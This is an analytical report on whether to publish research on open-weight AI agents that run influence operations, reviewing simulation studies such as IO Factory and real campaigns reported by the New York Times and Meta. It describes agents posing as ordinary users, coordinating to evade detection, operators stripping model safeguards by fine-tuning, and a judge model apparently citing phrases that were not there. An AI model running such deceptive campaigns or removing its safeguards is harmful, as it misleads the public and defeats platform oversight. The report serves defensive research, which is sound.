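# Publishing research on open-weight AI agents that run influence operations: misuse risk and defensive value

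## Influence operations, open-weight models and the question of publication

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what a population believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, sometimes through firms that sell the service. To help defenders prepare, researchers now simulate these operations with AI language models controlling the accounts, and publish the results. They often use models that anyone can download. The publications, or the downloadable models, may also make real campaigns easier to run. Researchers, reviewers and model developers have to decide whether the help to defenders is worth that risk.

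### How an influence operation works

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive attempts to change an audience's opinions, whether or not the content is true. Using a thousand fake accounts posing as neighbours to spread a true story therefore counts, while a state broadcaster lying under its own name does not. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the campaign, may want to persuade people, to stir up those who already agree, or simply to draw attention away from an awkward story.

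An influence operation has roughly five stages. The operator first plans the campaign by choosing an audience and a message. The operator then obtains accounts, which have to look like real people or real news outlets, and produces content for them to post. The next stage is distribution, which gets the content in front of the intended audience. Finally, the operator measures whether the campaign had any effect and decides what to change. Real campaigns skip stages and return to earlier ones.

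Investigators divide campaigns up in this way because each stage gives them a chance to stop one. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) set out a chain of ten links, based on the abuses that Meta's threat intelligence teams deal with. They argue that breaking any one link disrupts at least part of an operation. In their hypothetical example, investigators notice that a network registers its accounts through one obscure email provider and gives them computer-generated portraits. A platform that looks for this combination may catch the next batch of accounts before they post.

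Everyone struggles to measure the effects of influence operations. Clicks and shares are easy to count but are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, and Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the effects of their own campaigns. Some effects are clear, though. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online, organised both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have happened without it. But its wider reach was poor. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite an analysis of its 2016 Twitter campaign in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the analysts could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the campaign was not necessarily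 a complete failure.

Cost and quality limited such campaigns. Operators could use scripted bots, which were cheap but repetitive and could not hold a conversation. Or they could hire people. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *IO Factory*, a paper on simulated campaigns, that people wrote plausible posts but were slow and expensive. Even a large staff struggled to pass for many different ordinary people over months or years. Staff who did not know the target country well also gave themselves away with misused idioms or odd punctuation, and many campaigns were discovered because their accounts repeatedly pasted the same text.

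### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from the vast amount of writing its developer trained it on. Language models ease the trade-off between using bots, which repeat themselves, and paying staff to write, because a model can word the same message a thousand ways, in many languages, for very little money.

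When a language model only generates text, someone else has to post it. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read web pages, use accounts, keep notes and choose each step based on the last. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment and may divide up the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the harmless example of a literature review, where a lead agent splits the question into parts and assigns each to another agent. An influence campaign can have the same structure. Here, a campaign agent means an AI agent that controls an account and works towards a campaign's goal, whether in a simulation or on a real platform.

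In such systems, errors pass from one agent to the next, and agents that run on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way. These weaknesses cause problems for the operator but might help an investigator, who could look for the shared pattern of failure.

### Open-weight and hosted models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and modify it. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users access the model through the provider's service.

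According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model's host can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a think tank as fronts. OpenAI could disrupt them because the operators were using its service.

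The controls a company has over a hosted model don't extend to copies on other people's computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with an open-weight model, and they can remove the model's tendency to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models already in circulation have been fine-tuned in this way.

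The contrast between hosted and open-weight models has limits, because people also get around the safeguards on hosted models, and a company that rents out computing power could cut off an operator who uses it to run an open-weight model. But the operator can then run the same weights with another supplier.

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. The gap probably matters less for influence operations. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues already cited experiments in which readers found machine-written articles as credible as real news. If a weaker model is good enough, operators lose little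 when the strongest ones are available only through a provider's service.

### The warning about AI swarms

A January 2026 article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues is the usual starting point for the current debate. It is a policy article by 22 researchers and reports no experiment of its own. It discusses malicious AI swarms, which it defines as groups of AI agents with five features. The agents keep their identities and memories over time, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying what they write, adjust in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

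Much of what the article expects of individual posts written by language models was familiar, since Goldstein and colleagues had predicted cheap, tailored, non-repetitive propaganda three years earlier. Schroeder and colleagues add predictions about agents working as a group. One operator could direct thousands of personas without scripting each of them. The agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and fit their appeals to each. Because they would write differently from one another and post at different hours, they could evade detectors that look for suspicious similarity between accounts. They could also test many versions of a message at once and keep the ones that work. They need no rest, so a campaign could remain active in a community for years.

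The central harm in the article is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think, and this is reasonable so long as the others are independent. A swarm could supply hundreds of apparently independent voices with one author. Other harms follow a similar logic:

- coordinated harassment that drives journalists or politicians out of public life while looking spontaneous
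- different false pictures of the world for different communities, which makes agreement between them harder
- fabricated text spread across the web so that future language models train on it
- general distrust, as people who suspect that much of what they read is fake withdraw into private groups
- organised doubt about courts or electoral commissions, which could make it easier to postpone an election.

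Schroeder and colleagues present these as conditional claims that depend on how platforms and governments behave. The evidence for them varies. For the contamination of training text, they point to a pro-Kremlin network of websites that already seems to publish mainly for web crawlers. The claim that doubt could lead to emergency rule is speculation, and they introduce it as an extreme case.

Later work has not settled how close the threat is. Walulya (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence by October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. A month earlier, however, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) had reported in the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that crude campaigns of hundreds of agents were already running on Chinese open-weight models.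 DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, leaves open whether more and better propaganda changes public opinion.

The most systematic forecast is Gollwitzer's *AI swarms and democracy* (2026), which used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a set of statements and then rate the disputed ones again. The 63 participants proposed threats and countermeasures, and 47 of them rated the resulting list. They judged 29 of the 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives as the most likely threat, and swayed elections as the most severe but least likely. These are opinions, but they suggest planning more for a slow decline in how far people can trust what they read than for a stolen election.

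Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms costlier to run and easier to discover, though they do not expect to stop them outright. Platforms would continuously monitor accounts for unusual coordination, and this monitoring would be publicly audited. Such behavioural detection identifies campaigns by how accounts act, so nobody has to judge whether a post is true. Users could switch on labels for posts that probably come from a swarm. Stronger proof that an account belongs to a person would make fake accounts more expensive, but it would endanger dissidents who need anonymity. An international network of researchers and civil society groups would pool evidence, and regulators would target the market for fake engagement. Gollwitzer's experts, however, rated none of 39 countermeasures both effective and feasible. They considered the most effective ones, such as proof of personhood and legal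 liability for platforms, infeasible mainly for political reasons.

Schroeder and colleagues make one proposal in the article that bears directly on publication. They suggest that simulating swarms in artificial social networks "may be the only reliable window" into their behaviour, because defenders have to anticipate tactics that nobody has yet seen and they cannot look inside an operator's system. "Reliable" seems too strong, since a simulated swarm has only the abilities and audience that its builders gave it. But the underlying point is sound, and it gives researchers a reason to build systems similar to the ones they fear in order to study them.

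### Publishing a study and releasing a model

Whether to publish a study of simulated campaigns, and in how much detail, is a separate decision from whether to release a model's weights, and different people usually make the two. The debate tends to conflate them. Olejnik and colleagues ran their simulations on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and say that another model could take its place. Operators would therefore still have access to Gemma if the paper had not been published, and they could use the paper's design with another model if Google had never released Gemma. The two decisions overlap when a research team has itself modified a model, for instance by training it to run campaigns, because the new weights are then part of the research materials, which include everything the study could release, such as the paper, prompts, code, logs and data.

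The case for publishing is that defenders lack evidence, because platforms restrict access to their data and no single team sees a whole campaign. A published simulation gives defenders something to test detectors on and lets other scientists check whether its results hold up. But the same knowledge can also be used for harm. Goldstein and colleagues listed new capabilities from well-intentioned research among the main unknowns about future propaganda, and they expected easy-to-use tools to bring in operators who lack technical skill. A working system with its code is much closer to such a tool than a description of results is. The case for release depends largely on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible, which can differ greatly between a paper and its code.

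Releasing model weights has benefits far beyond the study of influence operations. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, audit it and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Some of these benefits also help defenders against propaganda. Walulya notes that the shortage of African-language training data weakens defences as well as attacks, and a model that local researchers can adapt is one remedy. The objection is that release is irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. Few people on either side want one rule for all models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would withhold only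 the most capable class of models from open release.

Releasing a model's weights does not commit anyone to publishing research, or vice versa. Casper and colleagues, who want a rigorous science of open-weight safety, ask for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. A developer can publish its safety tests without releasing the model, and a research team can describe an experiment fully while withholding the code needed to rerun it.

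Someone who has to decide can take the questions in this order:

1. What did the experiment do, what did it find, and which materials could the team release?
2. What can real operators already do without any of it?
3. Will a simulation answer the research question, or does the study need a live platform, with people on it who have not agreed to take part?
4. What would each item add for an attacker?
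5. What would each item add for defenders, and which of them would use it?
6. Given both answers, what should go to everyone, what only to vetted people, and what to nobody?
7. If there are model weights to release, do the benefits justify a step that nobody can take back?

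## What the published experiments did, found and released

Three recent studies tested different things, although authors and press offices have described them in much the same way, as evidence that AI agents can now run propaganda campaigns without people directing them. One simulated a whole campaign aimed at 10,000 artificial users, another examined how ten agents coordinate, and the earliest checked whether small models can stay in character. The researchers also released very different amounts of material.

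### A simulated campaign with a thousand agents

Olejnik and colleagues published IO Factory, software that simulates an influence operation from planning to evaluation, in August 2026. Three of its seven authors also co-wrote the *Science* article on AI swarms, which called for simulated swarms like this one.

The campaign takes place on an imitation social network. The accounts, follower links, posts, likes and feeds come from OASIS, an existing simulator that other researchers designed for very large populations of AI agents. IO Factory adds three kinds of actor:

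- simulated users, who have a persona and a place in the follower network, who read and post, and whose beliefs the researchers measure
- campaign agents, which look like ordinary accounts but receive private guidance
- a manager, which has no public account, reads summaries of the campaign's progress and writes that guidance.

A language model generates the behaviour of all three. At each step of the simulation, the software selects some agents and shows each of them part of the network, similar to a feed. The model proposes one action for each agent, such as posting or following someone, and a second call writes any text the action needs. A control program checks the action against the experiment's rules before it takes effect.

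The campaign has ten phases, which begin with studying the audience, continue with producing and amplifying content, and end with evaluation. The control program determines when each phase ends and can force the campaign into the next one if a phase lasts too long. The manager may send the campaign back to an earlier phase if the results are disappointing.

This campaign is easier to run than a real one for two reasons. The manager's summaries include how far the audience's beliefs have moved, which real operators struggle to find out. The campaign also faces no platform moderation or counter-campaigns, which Olejnik and colleagues leave to future work.

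The team ran two experiments. In one, the campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects at the same time. In the other, it tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Each experiment consisted of 13 matched pairs of runs on Gemma 4 31B. In the baseline run of a pair, 10,000 simulated users carried on by themselves. The active run had the same 10,000 users plus 1,000 campaign agents and the manager. The researchers then calculated

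shift = (change in average belief with the campaign) − (change in average belief without it)

and reversed the sign where the campaign wanted the belief to fall, so that a positive number always means success for the campaign.

All three beliefs shifted in the campaign's intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, the shift was 0.132 for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for trust in public institutions. The largest shift is about 3% of the scale.

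### How a simulated user's belief changes

The simulated users do not think a message over and decide whether they agree. Each one has a number from 0 to 10 for each belief, and a formula changes the number. When a user comes across a post, a language model acting as a judge reads it and rates its relevance to the belief, the direction it points in and how persuasive it is. The judge also gives its confidence in that reading. The change in the user's belief, Δ, is then

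Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The software adds Δ to the old value and keeps the result between 0 and 10. The table explains the symbols. The example values are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | how persuasive the post is | the judge | 0.6 |
| τ | how far the user trusts the account | the user's state in the simulation | 0.5 |
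| u | how readily this user changes | the user's state in the simulation | 1 |
| r | discount for having seen the post before | a count of earlier exposures | 1 |
| λ | how fast this belief can change | the researchers | 0.2 |
| d | which way the post points | the judge | +1 |
| γ | how confident the judge is | the judge | 0.8 |

Take a user whose support for eating insects stands at 5. The user sees a post in favour of it for the first time, and the formula gives

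Δ = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.048

so support rises to 5.048. If the same post turns up again, r is smaller. Suppose each earlier exposure halves it. The second exposure then adds 0.024 and the third 0.012, which brings the user to 5.084. The researchers set a floor under r, so repetition never quite stops working. A post that the judge considers irrelevant changes nothing, and a post against eating insects has a d of −1 and pushes the user back.

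Much of the result follows from this rule, which made the direction of the shift almost certain once the agents worked as intended. The active runs add 1,000 accounts that all push in one direction. If their posts reach users who have some trust in them, and the judge rates the posts as relevant and at least slightly persuasive, every exposure moves a user towards the campaign's goal. The formula doesn't allow a clumsy post to backfire, so a user can move away from the goal only by reading posts that argue the other way.

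The size of the shift depends heavily on values the researchers chose. Doubling λ doubles every step and so roughly doubles the shift. With the example values, three different posts would move a user by 0.144, more than the entire campaign moved the average user on insects. With λ at 0.02, the same shift would take thirty posts.

Olejnik and colleagues report that all three shifts are statistically significant (p < 0.001). With 13 pairs of runs, their test gives p-values that low when nearly every pair moves in the intended direction. Because the test counts each pair as one observation, it shows that the simulator's results are consistent across runs, but not whether people would respond the same way.

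The findings that do not follow from the formula are more informative. Gemma kept up its roles through a long campaign and wrote posts that the judge accepted as relevant. About half of the simulated users had some recorded interaction with a campaign agent. The experiments also differed in ways that were not written into the rule. On insects and Russia, the average user had about 50 rated exposures per belief, and roughly 30% of them changed the user's number. On public institutions, the average user had about 60, and 90% changed the number. Most of the movement on public institutions came while the agents were amplifying content, but on Russia and insects it came earlier, when they first published it.

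By the end of the active runs on public institutions, 43% of the simulated users' own measured posts touched on the topic. The figure was 4% for Russia and insects together. The team did not take this measurement in the baseline runs, so the users may have been talking about institutions even without the campaign.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of 1,000 extra accounts repeating a message, because the baseline runs had no campaign. That distinction matters for the debate about swarms. Runs with the same number of accounts pushing the same view, but no manager or shared plan, would help to separate the two effects. A second weakness is that the reported runs apparently used one model throughout, in which case Gemma was rating the persuasiveness of posts that Gemma had written.

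Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write repeatedly that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", and they warn that the judge's ratings are not ground truth and that a different model might behave differently. They also ran a larger simulation with 100,000 simulated users and 10,000 campaign agents, but present it only to show that the software works at that size. Their evidence about beliefs comes from the smaller runs.

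### The announcement of an autonomous operation

The public account of the same work made bolder claims. In the blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik opens by claiming to have run such an operation "under controlled conditions", and discloses in the next sentence that it ran inside a simulated platform. The post also claims that AI systems can now run a whole information campaign, and describes the result as a threat to platforms and a challenge for political systems. TechLetters' newsletter version strengthens the claim in the title by adding "end-to-end": *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*.

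The text of the blog post reports that all three beliefs moved, but it does not give the size of the shifts or repeat the caution about real persuasion. A reader who stopped there could easily think the campaign had persuaded somebody. Olejnik also goes beyond the paper on two points. The post describes the larger runs as producing results consistent with the smaller ones, but the paper claims only that the larger run executed. The post also cites runs on Qwen3.6, GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models as evidence that the system works across model families. In the paper, the runs on other models are preliminary, and the team says it has not established that agents behave alike across model families.

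The description "fully autonomous" is fair in one sense. People specified the beliefs to change, the direction and the limits, and after that nobody chose or approved individual actions. The manager could revise its guidance in light of the results. But people also wrote the sequence of ten phases and built a platform that let every agent in, while real platforms try to keep such accounts out. IO Factory demonstrates that a freely downloadable model can do the planning, writing, posting and adjusting, but it doesn't test whether the model can do so when someone is trying to stop it.

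Whether the claim to be "first" is accurate depends on what counts as an operation. Agents in an earlier simulation had already worked together to promote a candidate without human direction, although their campaign was much simpler.

### Ten agents and what they know about each other

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran that earlier simulation with colleagues in Naples and at Northwestern University. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined how much organisation campaign agents need before they start to coordinate. They presented the work at the Web Conference, a leading venue for internet research.

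They built a small imitation of the social network X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten were campaign agents, whose task was to promote a fictitious political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts active in the 2020 US election. Half of these leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. The team tried three conditions and ran each one ten times:

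- **Goal only.** The campaign agents know what they are promoting, but they don't know who else is promoting it.
- **Named teammates.** They also know which accounts are on their side.
- **Joint planning.** As well as knowing their teammates, they periodically review how their posts have performed and each propose strategies. A separate agent picks out the most popular proposals and sends them back to the group.

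The researchers measured how the agents behaved, using measures that other researchers had developed to detect real campaigns. They did not study whether anyone's beliefs changed. Density, for example, is the share of possible links among the ten agents that actually exist, where a link means that one agent has commented on or re-shared another's posts. To measure similarity, software turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. A score of 1 means the closest possible match.

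| Measure | Goal only | Named teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that go to each other's posts | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | n/a |
| Density of links within the group | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Overlap in what members re-share | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
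| Average number of posts in a chain that a campaign post sets off | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 | n/a |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that just telling agents who their teammates are produces almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. This holds for who interacts with whom, where naming teammates worked as well as joint planning or slightly better. The conclusion is less convincing for what the agents posted and re-shared. Overlap in re-shares was 0.08 higher with joint planning than when agents were given only the goal, and naming teammates accounts for only 0.03 of that increase. The similarity of posts rose by 0.05, of which naming teammates accounts for 0.01.

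The comparison has a more basic problem. The authors say the three conditions differ only in the information agents have, but the instructions in their appendix both name the teammates and order the agents to coordinate with them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement comes from the names, the order or both.

In the goal-only condition, agents that did not know of each other's existence still directed 83% of their re-shares to one another. If they had picked among the other 49 accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%. Sharing a candidate and a hashtag was enough for them to form a visible cluster.

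The effect on ordinary users was modest. They re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the goal-only condition and 1.19 times under joint planning. They commented no more often, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience. The share of original posts carrying the hashtag rose from 42% to 54%, but these figures appear to include the campaign agents' own posts, and people can use a hashtag without agreeing with it.

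The version of the paper that Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) first posted had three runs per condition, and the published version has ten. Most of the measurements changed slightly, as one would expect, but the hashtag figures are identical in both versions, including their standard deviations. The average numbers of re-shares and comments from ordinary users are also identical. The authors most likely carried these figures over, in which case the main evidence about the audience still rests on three runs.

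The team also ran the simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, apparently once per condition. On every measure reported, campaign agents again coordinated more when they were told who their teammates were or planned together than when they were given only the goal. But the campaign controlled one account in five, which the authors acknowledge is more than on real platforms, and the simulation had no moderators. Each round of the 50-agent version took about an hour on data-centre hardware, so a run of 50 rounds took about two days.

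Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. When the researchers swapped in smaller open-weight models, with 8 to 20 billion, the agents often failed to write campaign posts that fitted the conversation. This suggests that such a campaign needed a fairly capable model at the time. The required size has probably fallen since, because IO Factory ran on a model with 31 billion parameters.

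As with IO Factory, the publicity made stronger claims than the paper. In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), Ballon, writing for the university, quotes one of the researchers, Luca Luceri, as saying "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible". Ballon also notes that he was careful to describe the study as only a simulation. The two statements are compatible if the threat is that agents can coordinate. The study provides no evidence on whether such a campaign would survive on X, or sway anyone if it did.

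### Small models on a laptop

In the oldest of the three studies, *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) addressed the narrower question of whether a model small enough to run on a personal computer could maintain a political persona. Olejnik ran the tests on one powerful laptop, according to a summary for King's College London, *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025).

The study used three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. Olejnik defined eight personas, each combining a political position with a manner, such as far left and condescending. The study took 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. For every discussion and persona, each model wrote one reply to the original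 post and another to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total, and none were posted online.

Qwen3, running locally, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the persona's style, tone and political stance, and no human graded them. The models averaged about 4 to 4.4. A separate score, which can range from 0.9 to 4.6, combined how closely a reply fitted the persona's ideology with how forcefully it expressed that ideology. This score averaged about 3.4 to 3.7 for replies to the original post and 3.9 to 4.1 for replies to the opposing comment. Among the far-left and far-right personas, 42% to 64% of replies to the original post counted as extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 85% of replies to the opposing comment.

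Olejnik's two main conclusions are that the design of the persona mattered much more than the choice of model, so taking any one model away from operators would achieve little, and that arguing with an opponent made the personas more extreme. The second is not very surprising, since a character told to hold a position will usually defend it more forcefully right after an attack, and forcefulness is part of the score. The models refused none of the 11,520 requests, which may matter more for the question of misuse than either conclusion.

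The reliability of the scores depends on the judge, and an example in the paper's appendix gives reason to doubt it. The example is a sarcastic reply from a far-right persona in a discussion of whether the chicken or the egg came first. The printed reply mocks the idea of evolution and contains nothing overtly political. The judge gave it full marks for far-right ideology, citing phrases such as "liberal mental gymnastics" that do not appear in the printed reply. Either the paper prints the wrong reply or the judge made up its evidence. Olejnik repeated the scoring with the randomness in the judge turned off, and the scores barely changed, but consistent scores can still be wrong. There is no sign that Qwen3 favoured its own replies, as it gave them the lowest marks for staying in character.

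The models were also poor at the much simpler task of keeping to a requested length. Olejnik asked for replies of about 300 characters. When the models answered the original post, 3% to 25% of their replies, depending on the model, were within 20% of that length.

The study did not measure persuasion, and Olejnik does not claim that it did. But the experiments do not fully support the abstract's claim that influence operations run "end-to-end on commodity hardware", because they covered only writing and automatic scoring. The paper lists five components of an automated influence system, and the experiments tested two, the model and the persona. The agents had no lasting memory, did not decide when or where to act and had no connection to a platform. Olejnik regards the rest as a matter of integration effort. IO Factory partly supports this view, since a year later it combined most of the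 missing parts, but it did so on data-centre processors and inside a simulation.

Small models succeeded here although they failed in the Southern California study, probably because writing one short reply in character is much easier than following a conversation over many rounds and contributing to a campaign. An operator who only wants a stream of partisan replies could use a smaller model than one who wants a coordinated group.

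Olejnik also suggests that the personas' consistency could give them away, because real people vary more from one conversation to the next. That is plausible, but the study did not score human commenters for comparison.

### What each team released

None of the three papers reports fine-tuning a model, so there were no new weights to release, and no team reports having to train away a model's safeguards to make it write propaganda.

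Orlando and colleagues released the most. Their paper prints the instructions they gave the agents and links to the simulation code on Zenodo, a public archive for research materials. They also released an interactive dashboard that shows the growing network and the agents' posts. Olejnik and colleagues explain IO Factory's structure, phases and formula in some detail, but they do not print the prompts, and neither the first version of the paper nor the blog post links to code. They say they want IO Factory to become shared research infrastructure, so a release may follow.

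The laptop study falls in between. Its appendix prints the judge's prompts, but the text describes the personas without giving the full instructions behind them. The original discussions were already public, but the paper lists no repository for the code or the 11,520 replies. In the King's College summary, Olejnik calls for researchers to publish shared evaluation tools so that results can be compared across studies. The peer-reviewed journal Applied Cybersecurity & Internet Governance later also published the paper.

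The ethics statements deal mainly with people whom an experiment might harm directly. Olejnik explains that the work stayed offline and avoided real users. Orlando and colleagues say that their agents and data were simulated. They add two sentences about publication, saying that they emphasise general patterns over actionable advice for real campaigns and that documenting these dynamics openly helps platforms and defenders. They do not discuss how the released code and instructions might help an operator. The first version of the IO Factory paper has no section on ethics, dual use or code availability. The researchers may well have considered these questions, but readers cannot tell what they decided or why.

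| | Olejnik and colleagues, IO Factory (first version) | Orlando and colleagues | Olejnik, AI propaganda factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Public | Public | Public |
| Prompts | Not printed | Agents' instructions printed | Judge's prompts printed, persona instructions described |
| Code | No link given | Linked on Zenodo | No link given |
| Data | Summary results only | Dashboard showing networks and agents' posts | Summary results and a worked example; source discussions already public |
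| New model weights | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Ethics statement | None | Yes: simulated agents and data, no human subjects | Yes: offline, no real users |
| Dual-use assessment | None | No assessment, but a short defence of openness | None |

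## What operators already do with AI agents

Research on campaign agents makes influence operations easier only if it gives operators something they don't already have. By autumn 2026, governments and private firms were already using language models to write posts, invent personas and run accounts, and US officials said that a few had handed entire campaigns to agents. The evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from unnamed officials, and much of the rest from AI companies and platforms describing activity on their own services. Operators who run a model on their own machines are mostly discovered by accident.

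### The campaigns US officials described

The boldest claim about real campaign agents comes from a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation by Frenkel and colleagues, which reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. Officials called this one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages.

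Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One of those companies, IntelEye, denies running influence campaigns and says it bought its accounts for defensive research, according to the Jerusalem Post (2026). If it did buy the accounts, agents did not carry out the first stage of that operation.

The Iranian campaign worried officials most. In *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, they describe accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

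People who knew of the campaigns also called them crude. That is consistent with the claim that agents handled every stage, which is about how much of the work they did, not how well they did it. The officials may have good intelligence on what software the operators used, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their evidence.

### A probable match in Meta's report

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) allows a partial check of the *Times* article, which came out a month later. It describes an Iranian network whose accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts, tagged real journalists and politicians, and posted anti-Republican content. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. This is probably the same campaign, because the audience, tactics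 and dates match closely, though neither Meta nor the *Times* says so.

If it is, the campaign was smaller than the newspaper's report of hundreds of agents and nearly 80,000 followers suggests. Meta removed 35 accounts, 31 of them on Instagram. It describes operators who produced and amplified content, some of it AI-generated, but its summary of the case does not mention agents. The officials may have known more than Meta, since a platform can see how accounts behave but usually can't see the model behind them, and the campaign may have had more accounts on X and TikTok. Following a meme account also doesn't mean that someone noticed its politics, let alone agreed with them.

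### What operators use AI for on Meta's platforms

Meta found some form of generative AI in every network it disclosed in the report. A year earlier, it had regarded AI-generated content as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators. The finding covers everything from a single generated profile photo to automated production of text, images and video, so it is evidence that operators commonly use AI, but only weak evidence that their campaigns run autonomously.

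In one of the more elaborate operations, a Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, which was supposedly based in Israel and published an index of each country's sovereignty. The operators used AI to create profile photos of the institute's nonexistent analysts and videos of them speaking to the camera. They also posted fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. The operation attracted about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram.

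The clearest case of automation is a commercial operation based in Israel, which Meta believes worked for several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. The operators connected a large group of fake accounts to an AI platform's programming interface, so that the accounts could comment automatically on the main accounts' posts and make them look popular. Meta sees such cases as signs that AI is shifting from a tool for writing content to part of the system that distributes it. That is probably right, but the AI in this case only had to write relevant comments under posts, which doesn't require planning a campaign.

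The next table gives the reported size of eight of the networks. The account totals combine Facebook and Instagram.

| Origin and main target | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers | What Meta says AI produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; several countries | 1,259 accounts, 4 Pages | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram | Automated comments |
| France and Spain, probably for Russians; France and seven African countries | 14 accounts, 24 Pages | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | Not specified |
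| Iran; United States | 35 accounts | 79,400 on Instagram | Some of the content |
| Iran; mainly Azerbaijan | 111 accounts, 7 Pages | 23,600 on Facebook, 77,200 on Instagram | Images, and videos with invented characters |
| Russia; Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 16 accounts, 24 Pages | 64,600 on Facebook | Not specified |
| Russia; Armenia and Armenians abroad | 38 accounts, 13 Pages | 9,600 on Facebook, 10,400 on Instagram | Videos of invented people |
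| Ukraine and Bulgaria; United States and Europe | 88 accounts | 500 on Instagram | News articles |
| Russia; mainly France | 15 accounts, 9 Pages | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | An invented think tank's staff |

More AI did not reliably bring a larger audience. The network with the most Facebook followers spent about $21,400 on advertising. It attracted real people with patriotic advertisements and only later introduced politics into their feeds, a tactic that was possible long before language models. Spending on advertising did not guarantee a large audience either. The people behind the Burke Institute spent about $6,400 and had only a few hundred followers. Follower counts are also a rough measure, because followers can be fake. This is a particular concern with the Israeli network, whose automated accounts existed to inflate its apparent popularity.

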